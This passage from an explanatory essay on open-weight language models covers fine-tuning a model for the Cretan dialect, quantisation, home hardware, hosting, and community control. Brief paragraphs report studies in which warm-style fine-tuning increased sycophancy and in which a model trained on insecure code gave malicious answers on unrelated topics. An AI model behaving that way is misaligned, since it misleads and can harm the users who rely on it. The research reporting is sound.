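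The researchers then gave 61 people with no formal AI background an hour-long session with either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an older teaching tool. On average, the PatchLens group correctly answered 7.4 of 13 questions about language models, and the other group answered 8.7. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. PatchLens users experimented much more. Twenty-one of the 32 wrote their own prompts from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. They also rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group, despite their lower scores.

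So people who cannot program can use these tools and enjoy asking their own questions with them. The study did not test whether they could then predict a model's mistakes or fix one, which is what the guide needs. More such tools are appearing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, offer a web demonstration of the concepts in the middle layers of a Qwen model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their activation translators for several open models. All of these tools depend on open weights, because outsiders cannot access a closed model's activations.

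### Five ways to change a model

The guide can change a model's behaviour without understanding its calculations. She has five options, which get more expensive and more thorough further down the table.

| Step | What the user supplies | What changes | Skill it takes | How it commonly fails | Do closed services allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A few sentences | The text the model receives | Clear writing | The model never learned what she asks for, or slips back to its usual style | Yes |
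| Added documents | Files | The text the model receives | Choosing and updating the files | The program picks the wrong passage | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of examples | The weights, or a small correction to them | Preparing examples and testing the result | The model copies the wrong features or gets worse at something else | Often, for models the company selects |
| Merging | Two or more related models | The weights | Finding compatible models and testing the result | The models' changes interfere with each other | Not normally |
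| Full retraining | All the training data, code and a great deal of money | Everything | A specialist team | The money or the data runs out | No |

A model calculates its output, f(x; w), from the text x and the weights w. The first two steps change only x. If the guide writes "Answer in Cretan Greek" at the top of each conversation, the model can use only the Cretan Greek that training has already put into w.

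Chatzikyriakidis, Papadakis and colleagues (2025), in *GRDD+*, tested how well several models could already write Greek dialects. They asked each model for seven texts, mostly stories, in each of four dialects, and native speakers scored them from 1 (not dialect at all) to 5 (like a native). The results for Cretan ranged from almost useless to fairly good. The 16 speakers gave the open-weight Llama 3 with eight billion weights an average of 1.15, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.63, ChatGPT-5 2.49 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.79. All these models now have successors, so the guide should try a current one before doing anything harder.

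Adding documents is the best way to give a model facts. She can supply the museum's catalogue and opening hours, and a program searches them for passages relevant to each question and adds those to x. If the hours change, she edits the file. A glossary and some sample conversations might improve the dialect too. Chat services also have memory features that store details from earlier conversations, but *Knoll* (2025) criticises ChatGPT's version for giving users little control over what it keeps.

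People without technical training seem able to do this kind of setup. In a pilot study reported in *A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (2026), experts and laypeople were asked to adapt a chat agent to users such as elderly people by filling in profiles. The laypeople found the tool much harder to use but took about as long as the experts and needed about as much help. The profiles change how the agent behaves but not the model's weights.

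### Fine-tuning a model to write Cretan

Fine-tuning can teach a model a dialect that it barely knows. Adjusting all eight billion weights takes a lot of memory, so most people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the corrected table is

W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as in W. When the model runs, A reduces a list of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back into 4,096. The program adds the result to W's output. B starts out full of zeros, so the correction has no effect at first.

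The correction's whole effect in that table has to pass through those 16 numbers, which is usually enough for a change of style but less often enough for a large body of new knowledge. A and B for the whole model fit in a fairly small file. If the guide dislikes the result, she can delete the file and get the original model back.

A non-programmer can train a model without writing code. LLaMA Factory, a free program, has a page called LLaMA Board where users choose a model, a set of examples and a method from menus and press a button to start. Setting this up is harder, because she has to install the program with typed commands, put her examples into a structured text file and describe that file in another one. The page also asks for a learning rate and a number of passes through the data, and beginners have little basis for choosing either. If she sets them too high, the model may start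 to repeat her examples word for word.

To make training examples, she could copy the method in *GRDD+*. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues collected songs, folk tales, poems, web pages and translations in four dialects, including about 900,000 words of Cretan. They cut the text into 100-word pieces and put an instruction such as "Write in the Cretan dialect" before each one. Given the instruction and the first half of a piece, the model had to write the second half. This gave them 20,116 examples, 9,004 of them Cretan. Training at rank 16 took four to six hours per model on data-centre chips.

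The average score for Llama 3's Cretan rose from 1.15 to 3.67, and Llama 3.1's rose from 1.13 to 3.20. Krikri, a version of Llama 3.1 that had already received extra training on 56.7 billion tokens of Greek, went from 1.28 to 2.80. The guide would probably have picked Krikri for its extra Greek training, but Krikri's final score was the lowest of the three.

Other dialect projects have had similar success. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), native speakers rated a fine-tuned model 69% for correct Saudi dialect and another Arabic model 29%. But the two started as different models, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from fine-tuning. *Beyond WER* (2026) used LoRA to adapt a speech model to regional accents of English, with 9,000 recordings per region and about six hours on one chip.

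None of this quite matches what the guide wants, because a model trained to continue folk tales may answer a question about opening hours with a folk tale. She needs questions and answers in Cretan, probably many. *DialectLLM* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model of eight billion weights on artificial conversations in English dialects. On one test, the model's accuracy was 47% after training on about 4,400 examples (1.2% of the full set) and 93% after training on about 36,500 (10%). At three minutes per example, writing even 4,400 would take the guide 220 hours. She could instead correct drafts from a model that already writes decent Cretan, if its owner's terms allow her to train another model on its output.

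### Did it work, and what else changed?

The guide is better placed than most programmers to judge the dialect, because she speaks it. She should still ask other people, because the speakers who rated the Greek models agreed only moderately on the exact scores, and someone from eastern Crete may object to words that sound normal in Chania.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human judgement. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) adapted three open-weight models to Australian, Indian and Northern British English. In some versions, they rewarded the model when a program detected dialect features in its answers. The method that optimised most strongly for this reward did not produce the text that human judges found most dialectal. A separate analysis also found fewer recognisable dialect markers in its text than in text from the other methods.

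The same study found that training a model on a dialect can weaken its other abilities. The researchers first trained each model further on about 20 million tokens of regional English. After this stage, the Qwen model's score on a set of reasoning problems fell from 70.0 to 55.9, a drop that someone who checked only the dialect would have missed. Later stages of training raised the score to between 73 and 74. On a test of language understanding, the Qwen and Gemma models stayed below their original scores in every version, while the Llama model recovered only in its Indian and Northern British versions.

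Ordinary tests can also miss it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to answer in a warmer style. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a training set of 1,617 conversations, in which they had rewritten the model's replies to sound friendlier while keeping the content. Except for one small model, the new versions did about as well as the old ones on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. But on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user's message included a false belief.

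To check whether fine-tuning itself had caused this, the researchers also trained three of the models to answer coldly, using the same conversations. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the warm style was probably the cause. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, so even the first step in the table can have side effects.

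This matters to the guide because people tend to use dialect with friends and family, so her examples will probably be warm in tone. Training on them might make her model agree with a visitor who insists that the Romans built Knossos. Nobody seems to have tested whether dialect training has this effect.

She would struggle to detect it alone. If her model originally got 8 of 40 factual questions wrong, an increase of 7.4 percentage points would mean about 11 wrong answers, and chance could easily produce that difference. To detect it reliably by the usual statistical standards, she would need to ask each version about 500 questions, and someone would have to mark about a thousand answers.

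Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), earlier studies found that as few as 100 harmless examples can seriously damage safety training. But Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. *DataShield* (2026) proposes a filter that removes the riskiest examples before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects the examples don't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about a fifth of the time. A museum that lets children use the guide's model should therefore test its refusals and its answers on other subjects, as well as its Cretan.

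No published study seems to have followed non-programmers through collecting examples, fine-tuning a language model and checking the result. The dialect studies measured what researchers achieved. In *PRISM-X* (2026), ordinary people judged models that researchers had adapted. Each participant talked to four models side by side: an unchanged one, one fine-tuned on many people's preferences, one fine-tuned for that participant, and one given personalised instructions. They ranked the four by preference and by how likely each was to have been personalised for them. The guide could similarly ask colleagues to compare her model with the original without telling them which is which.

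### Merging and full retraining

If fine-tuning makes the model worse at facts, the guide might combine it with another version that is good at them. Suppose W is a table of weights in the original model, W₁ the same table in her Cretan version, and W₂ the same table in a version that someone else fine-tuned to answer questions carefully. A simple merge is

W + a(W₁ − W) + b(W₂ − W)

The numbers a and b set how much of each change to keep. With both at 1, the merged model receives both changes in full, and lowering either number weakens the corresponding change. Free programs such as mergekit do the arithmetic from a short settings file. The guide needs only models that other people have published, with no examples or training run.

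Merging works best with models that have the same architecture and started from the same weights. Even then, the two changes may push the same weight in opposite directions, so the merged model could write worse Cretan and answer no more carefully. Nobody can reliably predict the outcome from the files, so she has to try several values of a and b and repeat her tests each time.

She cannot fully retrain a model, partly because of the cost and partly because she has too little Cretan text. *GRDD+* contains about 1.5 million words of Cretan, whereas models such as Olmo 3 train on trillions of tokens. A model trained only on Cretan would never learn to hold a conversation. She would need to add a large amount of other text, and at that point it makes more sense to start from an existing model. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) did this for Québec French, by continuing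 a model's training on 86 million tokens of regional text. The paper calls that a very small amount, but few dialects have so much text in digital form.

### What the guide could do without the weights

A closed service would let her take the first two steps, and often the third. *DataShield* describes fine-tuning as a service that mainstream providers widely offer, and Ibrahim and colleagues adapted GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service without having its weights. Going by the results in *GRDD+*, the guide might not need fine-tuning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote slightly better Cretan when given only an instruction than any of the fine-tuned open models did. For Cypriot and Pontic Greek, Claude and the best fine-tuned model did about equally well.

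Having the weights matters more for what happens to her work afterwards. A LoRA correction fits only the exact weights it was trained with. If a company hosts the model and retires it, her A and B become useless, and she has to fine-tune and test a new model. If she downloads the model, she can keep using it with her correction for as long as she has a machine that can run them. A company also decides which models she may fine-tune, and it can reject her examples, perhaps because its filter flags Cretan folk songs about blood feuds. Without the weights, she could not merge the company's model with another one or have a university examine the activations behind a strange answer.

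## Can ordinary users run a capable model on their own computers?

The museum guide in Chania needs a computer with enough fast memory to run her Cretan model at home.

### How much memory a model needs

A computer that runs a model reads most or all of the weights again for every token. It therefore has to keep them in its working memory (RAM) or in the separate memory of a graphics card, because a disk is much slower. The space they take up is

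memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Reducing them to 4 bits makes the file a quarter of the size:

| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of RAM |
| 31 billion | 62 GB | 15.5 GB | A 24 GB graphics card, or a PC with 32 GB of RAM |
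| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A PC with 64 GB of RAM |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server |

These figures cover only the weights. The program also stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation to avoid recalculating them. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, these results take about 131 kilobytes per token. If the guide gives the model 8,000 tokens of catalogue and conversation, she needs about 1 GB more memory than the weights take. At the model's limit of about 128,000 tokens, the results would take about 17 GB, over four times as much as the weights. The technology blog Intelligibberish (2026) gives a practical figure of about 20 GB for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 at 4 bits, well above the 15.5 GB in the table.

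### What happens when a program rounds the weights

Quantisation reduces the number of bits used to store each weight. In one common method, the program divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores one scale for each group. For example, a group whose largest weight is 0.14 might have a scale of 0.02. The program divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to one of 16 whole numbers, which fits into 4 bits. A weight of 0.053 becomes 3, and when the model runs, the program multiplies 3 by 0.02 and gets 0.06. The scale takes 16 bits, or half a bit for each weight in the group, so a "4-bit" file uses about 4.5 bits per weight. Kimi K3 stores 2.8 trillion weights in 1.56 terabytes, which is also about 4.5 bits per weight.

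Each of these errors is small, but there are billions of them. In 2023 the developers of llama.cpp, a free program for running models, measured the effect on a Llama model with seven billion weights. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 2% in a 4-bit version and about 15% in a version close to 2 bits. The increase is usually smaller for larger models.

Average scores may hide the losses that matter to a particular user. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Cohere found that quantisation did more harm in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, and that automatic tests greatly underestimated the harm people noticed. In Japanese, scores fell by an average of 1.7% on automatic tests, but human ratings fell by 16%. Greek does not use the Latin alphabet either, so the guide should judge how well the quantised version she will use handles Cretan, rather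 than relying on the 16-bit original.

### Why large models are slow at home

If a computer has to read every weight for every token, the most tokens it can produce per second is its memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can read per second) divided by the size of the model. An ordinary recent laptop reads about 90 GB per second, so it can run the guide's 4 GB model at up to about 22 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read English. Greek text will appear more slowly because models usually split Greek words into more tokens. With similar memory bandwidth, a 70-billion-weight model could produce fewer than three tokens per second.

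Graphics cards are popular because their memory is much faster. A 24 GB card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second, which allows a theoretical maximum of 50 tokens per second from a 20 GB model. Intelligibberish reports more than 30 tokens per second for Gemma 4 on a 24 GB card, which is plausible because no program reaches the maximum.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts to reduce how many weights the computer reads for each token. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small calculation picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion per token, which makes it much faster than an ordinary model of the same size. The computer must still keep all the experts ready, because the next token may need different ones in every layer.

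A program can leave the experts on a disk and load them when it needs them. For Kimi K2 at 4 bits, it has to read about 16 GB per token. A fast laptop disk delivers about 7 GB per second, so each token takes more than two seconds and a 300-word answer takes around 15 minutes. Models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer would take hours.

Even the smaller models of this kind can be too large for a graphics card's memory. Intelligibberish recommends the 26-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 for 16 GB cards but lists its size as 18 GB, so some of it would have to go into the computer's slower RAM.

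### The computers people have

The best regular data on home computers come from gamers, whose machines are probably better than average. In the September survey by Steam (2026), Valve's online game shop, 42% of computers had 32 GB of RAM, 38% had 16 GB, and about 10% had less than 16 GB. By November, 16 GB had become more common than 32 GB, at 41% to 37%, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026).

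The figures for graphics memory changed even more. Between the two surveys, the share of computers with 8 GB rose from 27% to 35%, while the share with 24 GB fell from 5.5% to 2.3%. These shifts are too large to come from gamers changing their hardware over two months. The survey's sample varies, and in September the share of users with Steam set to simplified Chinese had jumped by 7.4 percentage points. In August, Lilly (2026) had already warned in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* that an apparent move to 16 GB cards might be an anomaly in the data. Both surveys still support the rough conclusion that most gamers can run an eight-billion-weight model, many can run one with 20 or 30 billion weights more slowly, and almost none can run the largest.

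People with older or cheaper machines can still run a much weaker model. According to Intelligibberish, the smallest Gemma 4 needs about 1.5 GB and can run on a phone. purplesyringa, in *Programming used to be free*, describes learning to program as a child on obsolete computers, where free tools were slow but still worked. A compiler might take five minutes instead of two, whereas language models become "straight up unusable" without enough memory. For a child with no money, purplesyringa writes, the difference between $0 and $1 was the difference between "possible" and "unachievable". purplesyringa's argument overstates the problem for small models but is right about capable ones, and it describes a real change from earlier free software. Freedom 0 never guaranteed that a program would work on a particular machine, but this mattered little when most free programs ran on nearly all machines.

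### Memory is getting more expensive

In its December forecast, the market researcher IDC expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027 and sales to fall to 227 million machines, the fewest since 2005 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). The main cause is demand for memory from AI data centres. Supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, and IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028. People also need memory to run models on their own computers, so demand from companies that run models on servers is making home use more expensive.

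Manufacturers can also respond by putting less memory into each machine, as IDC (2026) predicted in February. The research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for laptop memory to rise by more than 80% in the first quarter of 2026. It also predicted that 8 GB will become much more common in mid-priced laptops, according to Notebookcheck. On such a machine, the guide's model would have to share limited memory with the operating system and her web browser. She might do better to buy now, since Gangwar mentions holiday offers of laptops with 16 GB for less than $500.

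### How far behind is a model that fits at home?

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the performance of the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card then cost less than $2,500. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, the gap was 6 or 7 months on three measures, including tests of science and general knowledge, and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This is still the latest careful measurement, and as of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research on the subject, contained no newer result for home hardware.

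Steam found that card in only 0.38% of computers in September. The largest models in Epoch's comparison have about 33 billion weights, which would take 66 GB at 16 bits, so they must be quantised to fit into the card's 32 GB. But published test scores usually come from the unquantised version. Epoch also warns that small open models are more likely to have been tuned for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

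Results on private tests support this warning, because developers cannot tune a model for questions they have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models of any size trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests, but only 4 to 6 on public ones. More recently, Epoch AI put the average gap for the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. That figure includes models the size of Kimi K3, so it reflects how well open-weight models perform on a server and is little guide to how well they perform on a laptop.

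Much smaller models have also improved quickly, at least on tests. In Epoch AI's data, an eight-billion-weight model from DeepSeek scored 61% on graduate-level science questions in May 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini eight months earlier. The guide should not expect the same progress in Cretan, because an eight-billion-weight model has less room for rare words and obscure facts than a large one. In the Greek dialect study, the small Llama model could hardly write Cretan until the researchers fine-tuned it.

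*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Over that period, these models' best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 to 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but doubling a test score does not mean doubling intelligence. The laptop runs a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash with weights rounded to roughly 2 bits each, so if 47 is the original model's score, the laptop's version would probably score lower. Even so, people who bought that laptop in 2024 have been able to run a far better model every few months without replacing any hardware.

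For many purposes this progress matters more than the gap. The guide needs a model that answers questions about Minoan pottery in decent Cretan. Once her laptop can run one, she loses little if a closed model is a year ahead at mathematics. Someone who wants help with a difficult legal dispute has more reason to want the best model available, which will not fit on a home computer.

### Installing a model

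Installing a model on a home computer used to require typing commands, but programs such as LM Studio, Jan and Ollama now provide a window with a chat box. A user downloads one of these programs, searches its catalogue for a model and clicks to download the model, which is several gigabytes. The user can then chat with it without an internet connection.

Choosing the file is the hardest part. The same model may appear in a dozen versions with names such as "Q4_K_M", which means a particular kind of 4-bit quantisation. LM Studio helps by estimating whether a version will fit on the computer. If she picks one that is too large, it may fail to load or produce only a word every few seconds. The program also limits how much text the model can take in at once. If the limit is too low, the program may drop the start of a long conversation, including her instruction to answer in Cretan, which a beginner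 would probably mistake for a fault in the model.

Volunteers make many of the quantised files, so she has to trust that a stranger hasn't altered the weights. The usual file formats hold only data, but some older ones could run hidden commands when a program opened them. Her fine-tuned version takes more work than a standard model because she has to convert the Cretan correction into the program's format, which often still means typing commands.

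A user's freedom also depends on the program that runs the model. LM Studio costs nothing but is proprietary, so she cannot have someone inspect its code to confirm that it keeps her conversations on her computer. Jan and llama.cpp are free software. She could run a freely licensed model in a nonfree program, or the reverse, and the model's download page will not show which combination she has.

### Free programs on nonfree chips

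Even with free software, an ordinary user will probably depend on a chip whose maker keeps part of its design secret. In a Munich lecture reported in Ermert's *Richard Stallman*, Stallman said that the free software movement cannot write a free compiler for Nvidia's graphics chips because "we don't know their instruction set", the instructions that the chips carry out. Nvidia documents an intermediate language for programmers, but its proprietary software translates this language into the chip's real instructions. Users therefore cannot fully study or change the last step between the model and the hardware.

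Stallman's claim is a little too strong. Nvidia's secrecy has made free software for its chips late and slow, but not impossible. Volunteers and companies working on Mesa, a collection of free graphics drivers, have written a compiler for recent Nvidia chips, partly by working out the instructions themselves. With this compiler, the chips can run some models, though usually more slowly than with Nvidia's software, and they still need Nvidia's firmware to start. AMD publishes the instruction sets of its graphics chips. The guide can also run an eight-billion-weight model on her laptop's main processor, for which free compilers have existed for decades.

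Designing a free chip would not solve the problem for ordinary users. Stallman said in Munich that people could design one, but making it would be far too expensive. People who cannot program lose little day to day because the instructions are secret, but they depend on how long Nvidia chooses to support an old card.

### Is an open model on a server still SaaSS?

People whose computers can't run an open-weight model can use one on a company's server. Subscribers to a mailing list for Emacs, the text editor Stallman created, disagreed about whether this takes away the users' freedom. Stallman wrote that all language models on servers are "service as a software substitute" (SaaSS), and that SaaSS is always unjust.

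One subscriber replied that this was too sweeping for people with weak computers. If the model has a free licence and anyone who buys the necessary hardware can run the same model at home, the subscriber argued, then users of the service keep their freedom and have simply chosen not to buy the hardware. Another compared recreating a model with compiling a program. Free software advocates insist that users must be able to compile Emacs from its source code, but they do not expect each user to do so. Similarly, this subscriber argued, it should be possible to recreate a large model, but requiring every user to do so would be very limiting.

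The comparison works better for training a model than for running one. A user who has somebody else compile Emacs still runs it on her own computer, where nobody else can replace it. But if a company runs her model, it reads her questions and can change the model between answers. Stallman is therefore right by his own definition, which depends on who controls the computing while it happens. The first reply is about whether the user could leave, which is a separate question. The freedom to buy hardware also helps little with the largest models, since few people could afford a machine with more than 1.56 terabytes of memory to run Kimi K3.

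Stallman also cares about users being able to move their work off a server. A subscriber suggested that people might need to improve free models together on a shared server, somewhat as they write Wikipedia, and worried that this would be hard without SaaSS. Stallman answered that if those people cannot move their work elsewhere, they are "in effect prisoners of that server". He called it crucial that they have "the feasible freedom of copying their modified versions off that platform" to any other with suitable hardware. This condition is stricter than a legal right to copy, because copying must also be feasible. A host that permits users to copy their versions but provides no way to download them would fail it, and so might a model that only one company has the machines to run.

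### Which kinds of control survive

Open weights let companies compete to run the same model. Seven companies offered Kimi K3 at its release. By Pettit's standard, this competition reduces each host's power, because users who dislike a price or a policy can switch to another host, but they still cannot see what the host is doing. A host can add hidden instructions to every conversation, or save money by quantising the model more heavily than it admits. An ordinary user would notice only that the answers had got worse. In 2025, Moonshot published a tool for testing companies that hosted Kimi K2, because the same weights behaved differently from one host to another.

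She can get more control by renting a whole server and running her own copy of the model on it, but she pays much more. A host reads the weights once to calculate the next token for dozens of customers at the same time, so they share the cost of this slowest step, whereas she would pay for all of it. One specialised chip with 80 GB of memory could run a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost about $1,460 a month, or $120 if she switched it on for two hours a day. Kimi K3 would need at least 20 such chips, costing at least $40 an hour. She would also have to set up the server, which is harder than installing LM Studio.

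| What the user wants | Closed model on its developer's server | Open model at a host | Own copy on a rented server | Own computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the same version | Until the developer retires it | Until the host drops it, then perhaps at another | Yes | Yes |
| To take a fine-tuned version elsewhere | No | If the host lets her download it | Yes | Yes |
| To know which model is answering | She has to trust the developer | She has to trust the host or run tests | Yes | Yes |
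| To keep her text private | No | No | The server's owner could probably read it | Yes, if her programs send nothing out |
| To work without a connection | No | No | No | Yes |

The first two rows show what open weights add for people who depend on a host. These benefits matter most to someone who prepares to leave her host before she has to. Storing a model costs far less than running it, and even Kimi K3 fits on a two-terabyte disk. If the guide someday fine-tunes a model too large for her laptop, she can keep the original weights and her correction at home and take both to another host when the first one closes or raises its prices.

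## Can communities and public bodies control models on users' behalf?

The museum guide in Chania now has a model and a Cretan correction on her own disk. If she publishes the correction, a hotel owner in Heraklion can use it without collecting any folk tales. This is collective control, the free software movement's main answer for people who do not program. With models, such control depends largely on what the group can still do after the original developer stops helping.

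### How adapted models spread

The guide would probably publish her correction on Hugging Face. Suppose she began with a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A label on her page names Alibaba's original as the base model. Another volunteer adds her correction to the base model and compresses the result to 4 bits, and someone else merges it with a version that answers more carefully. Each upload is a derivative, which other people can adapt again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of derivatives through 1.86 million models, some over many generations.

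By the end of November 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than three million public models and over 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report. The Qwen total depends on what counts as a derivative. In August, Hugging Face had counted 151,448, as Constellation Research reported, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen.

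Very few of these models have many users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of the August report, says that 1.5% of the site's models received 99.2% of downloads, and that 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads each. In March, Hugging Face put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at about half. The two reports probably counted downloads differently, because new uploads cannot explain such a large rise.

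The spring report also attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the top 200 models, which looks like a mistake. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which the report cites, gives the same percentage for the 2,875 models that reached the weekly top 200 at any time between June 2020 and August 2025. Those are still only about 0.3% of the 851,000 models studied. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, since automatic programs fetch the same files repeatedly and a company may download a model once to serve millions of customers.

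Authorship of open-weight models has spread out more than their use. Longpre and colleagues found that models from companies fell from 69% of downloads in 2022 and earlier to 37% in 2025, while models from individual users rose from 17% to 39%. Groups that convert and compress other developers' models have also become important. One, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Such groups influence which version a beginner sees first, but the base model's developer has already determined most of what that version can do. Longpre and colleagues therefore sometimes credit a download to that developer instead of whoever uploaded the copy.

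Documentation is uneven. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2.67 million models and removed recent uploads and small files, which left 967,002. Only 66,909 of those had at least two "likes" from users. Within this group, the most popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers and source code. Good documentation may attract users, or well-known developers may have more time to write it. Code examples would not help the guide much, and someone who needs a model for a rare dialect is likely to end up choosing among the 900,000 models that the study left out. Some of those may still serve their users well, since Hugging Face reports steady activity in small communities built around particular languages.

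### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A free software project has a main version that collects its members' improvements, but a family of models usually has no such version after the base model.

| Step | Free software project | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A user reports a fault | Programmers look for the lines that cause it | The developer can seldom find the cause, but may add examples to later training |
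| A volunteer offers a fix | Changed lines of source code | Changed weights, or new examples |
| Others check the fix | They read the lines and run tests | They run tests |
| The project accepts it | The fix joins everyone else's in the main version | The fix usually stays in the volunteer's own version |
| A new version comes out | It includes the fix | The volunteer has to train the fix again |
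| The developer leaves | Volunteers continue from the same source code | Volunteers adapt the last version, but need a new training run to replace it |

The musician's fix for ".amb" files was a line that the program's developers could read before accepting it. If the guide sent Alibaba her correction, its engineers could test the model's Cretan but could not read what else her correction had changed. Combining it with hundreds of other volunteers' corrections might spoil them all.

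*Software Freedom as Civic Care* (Tang, 2026) explains why trust in shared software depends on people being able to read the changes. Audrey Tang, a programmer who became Taiwan's first digital minister, once ran a project that let anyone who had sent in a single fix change the main version directly. It attracted about 200 contributors in a year. This was safe because members could see every change, find the one that had caused a fault, and undo it. The method fails when people cannot read the changes. In the attack on xz, a compression program used throughout Linux systems, part of the back door was in a test file that nobody read because it was not text. A model's weights file consists entirely of data that people cannot read.

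A group can still build something lasting if it shares its examples and tests. Suppose a Cretan cultural association keeps the roughly 9,000 Cretan examples from the Greek dialect study and a list of questions that native speakers have marked. When a better base model appears, a member who knows how to fine-tune can repeat the process in a few hours. Even renting eight chips for six hours at $2 an hour each would cost less than $100. The examples and questions are the closest thing the association has to source code, and people who cannot program can write and correct them.

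Developers can also adopt a community's methods more easily than its weights. In 2023, hobbyists found ways to make Llama handle longer texts than Meta had trained it for. Researchers refined one of these into a method called YaRN, which both DeepSeek and Alibaba later used in their models. This was a community contribution, although the people who made it were skilled programmers.

### What happened when Meta changed course

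When the company behind Redis, a widely used database program, dropped its free licence in March 2024, programmers copied the last free version and continued developing it as Valkey. Redis later offered a free licence again. Users who had never read either program's code got a maintained successor and some leverage over the original company.

Meta's Llama is the nearest comparison among models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) measured each model family's share of new derivatives, excluding copies only converted for home use. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% to 69%. Much of this shift was due to Alibaba's better models and had begun before Meta stepped back. But Meta released few open models after Llama 4 in April 2025, and its next family began in April 2026 with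 a closed model, announced in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*.

People who had downloaded Llama still had it, and volunteers kept adapting the old versions, but no community trained a Llama 5. Most people moved to another company's models. In January 2025, Llama models processed 37.4% of the text handled by the ten most used open models on OpenRouter. A year later, no Llama model was in the top ten.

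By Pettit's standard, this ability to leave gave users some protection from Meta, but it also made them depend on Alibaba, which publishes models for its own reasons and kept its largest 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, closed. Volunteers and rival companies can continue Valkey from the same source code, whereas Qwen users depend on somebody deciding to pay for another base model.

Meta has since returned to open weights, but only in part. In August 2026 it published, under Apache 2.0, Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on one home graphics card (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In October it kept its best models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which is weaker than those two but much larger than Glimmer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026)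 describes running the model's 816 billion weights at home on two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 GB of memory each.

That model's licence is far more restrictive than Glimmer's. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists an acceptable use policy, a requirement to display "Built with Muse", and a separate licence for companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month. The terms also cover the model's output and its derivatives. Lambert expects that many people will ignore the terms and that Meta will pursue only the worst violations. A library or a school can hardly base a public service on the hope that the licence won't be enforced, though a hobbyist might accept that risk.

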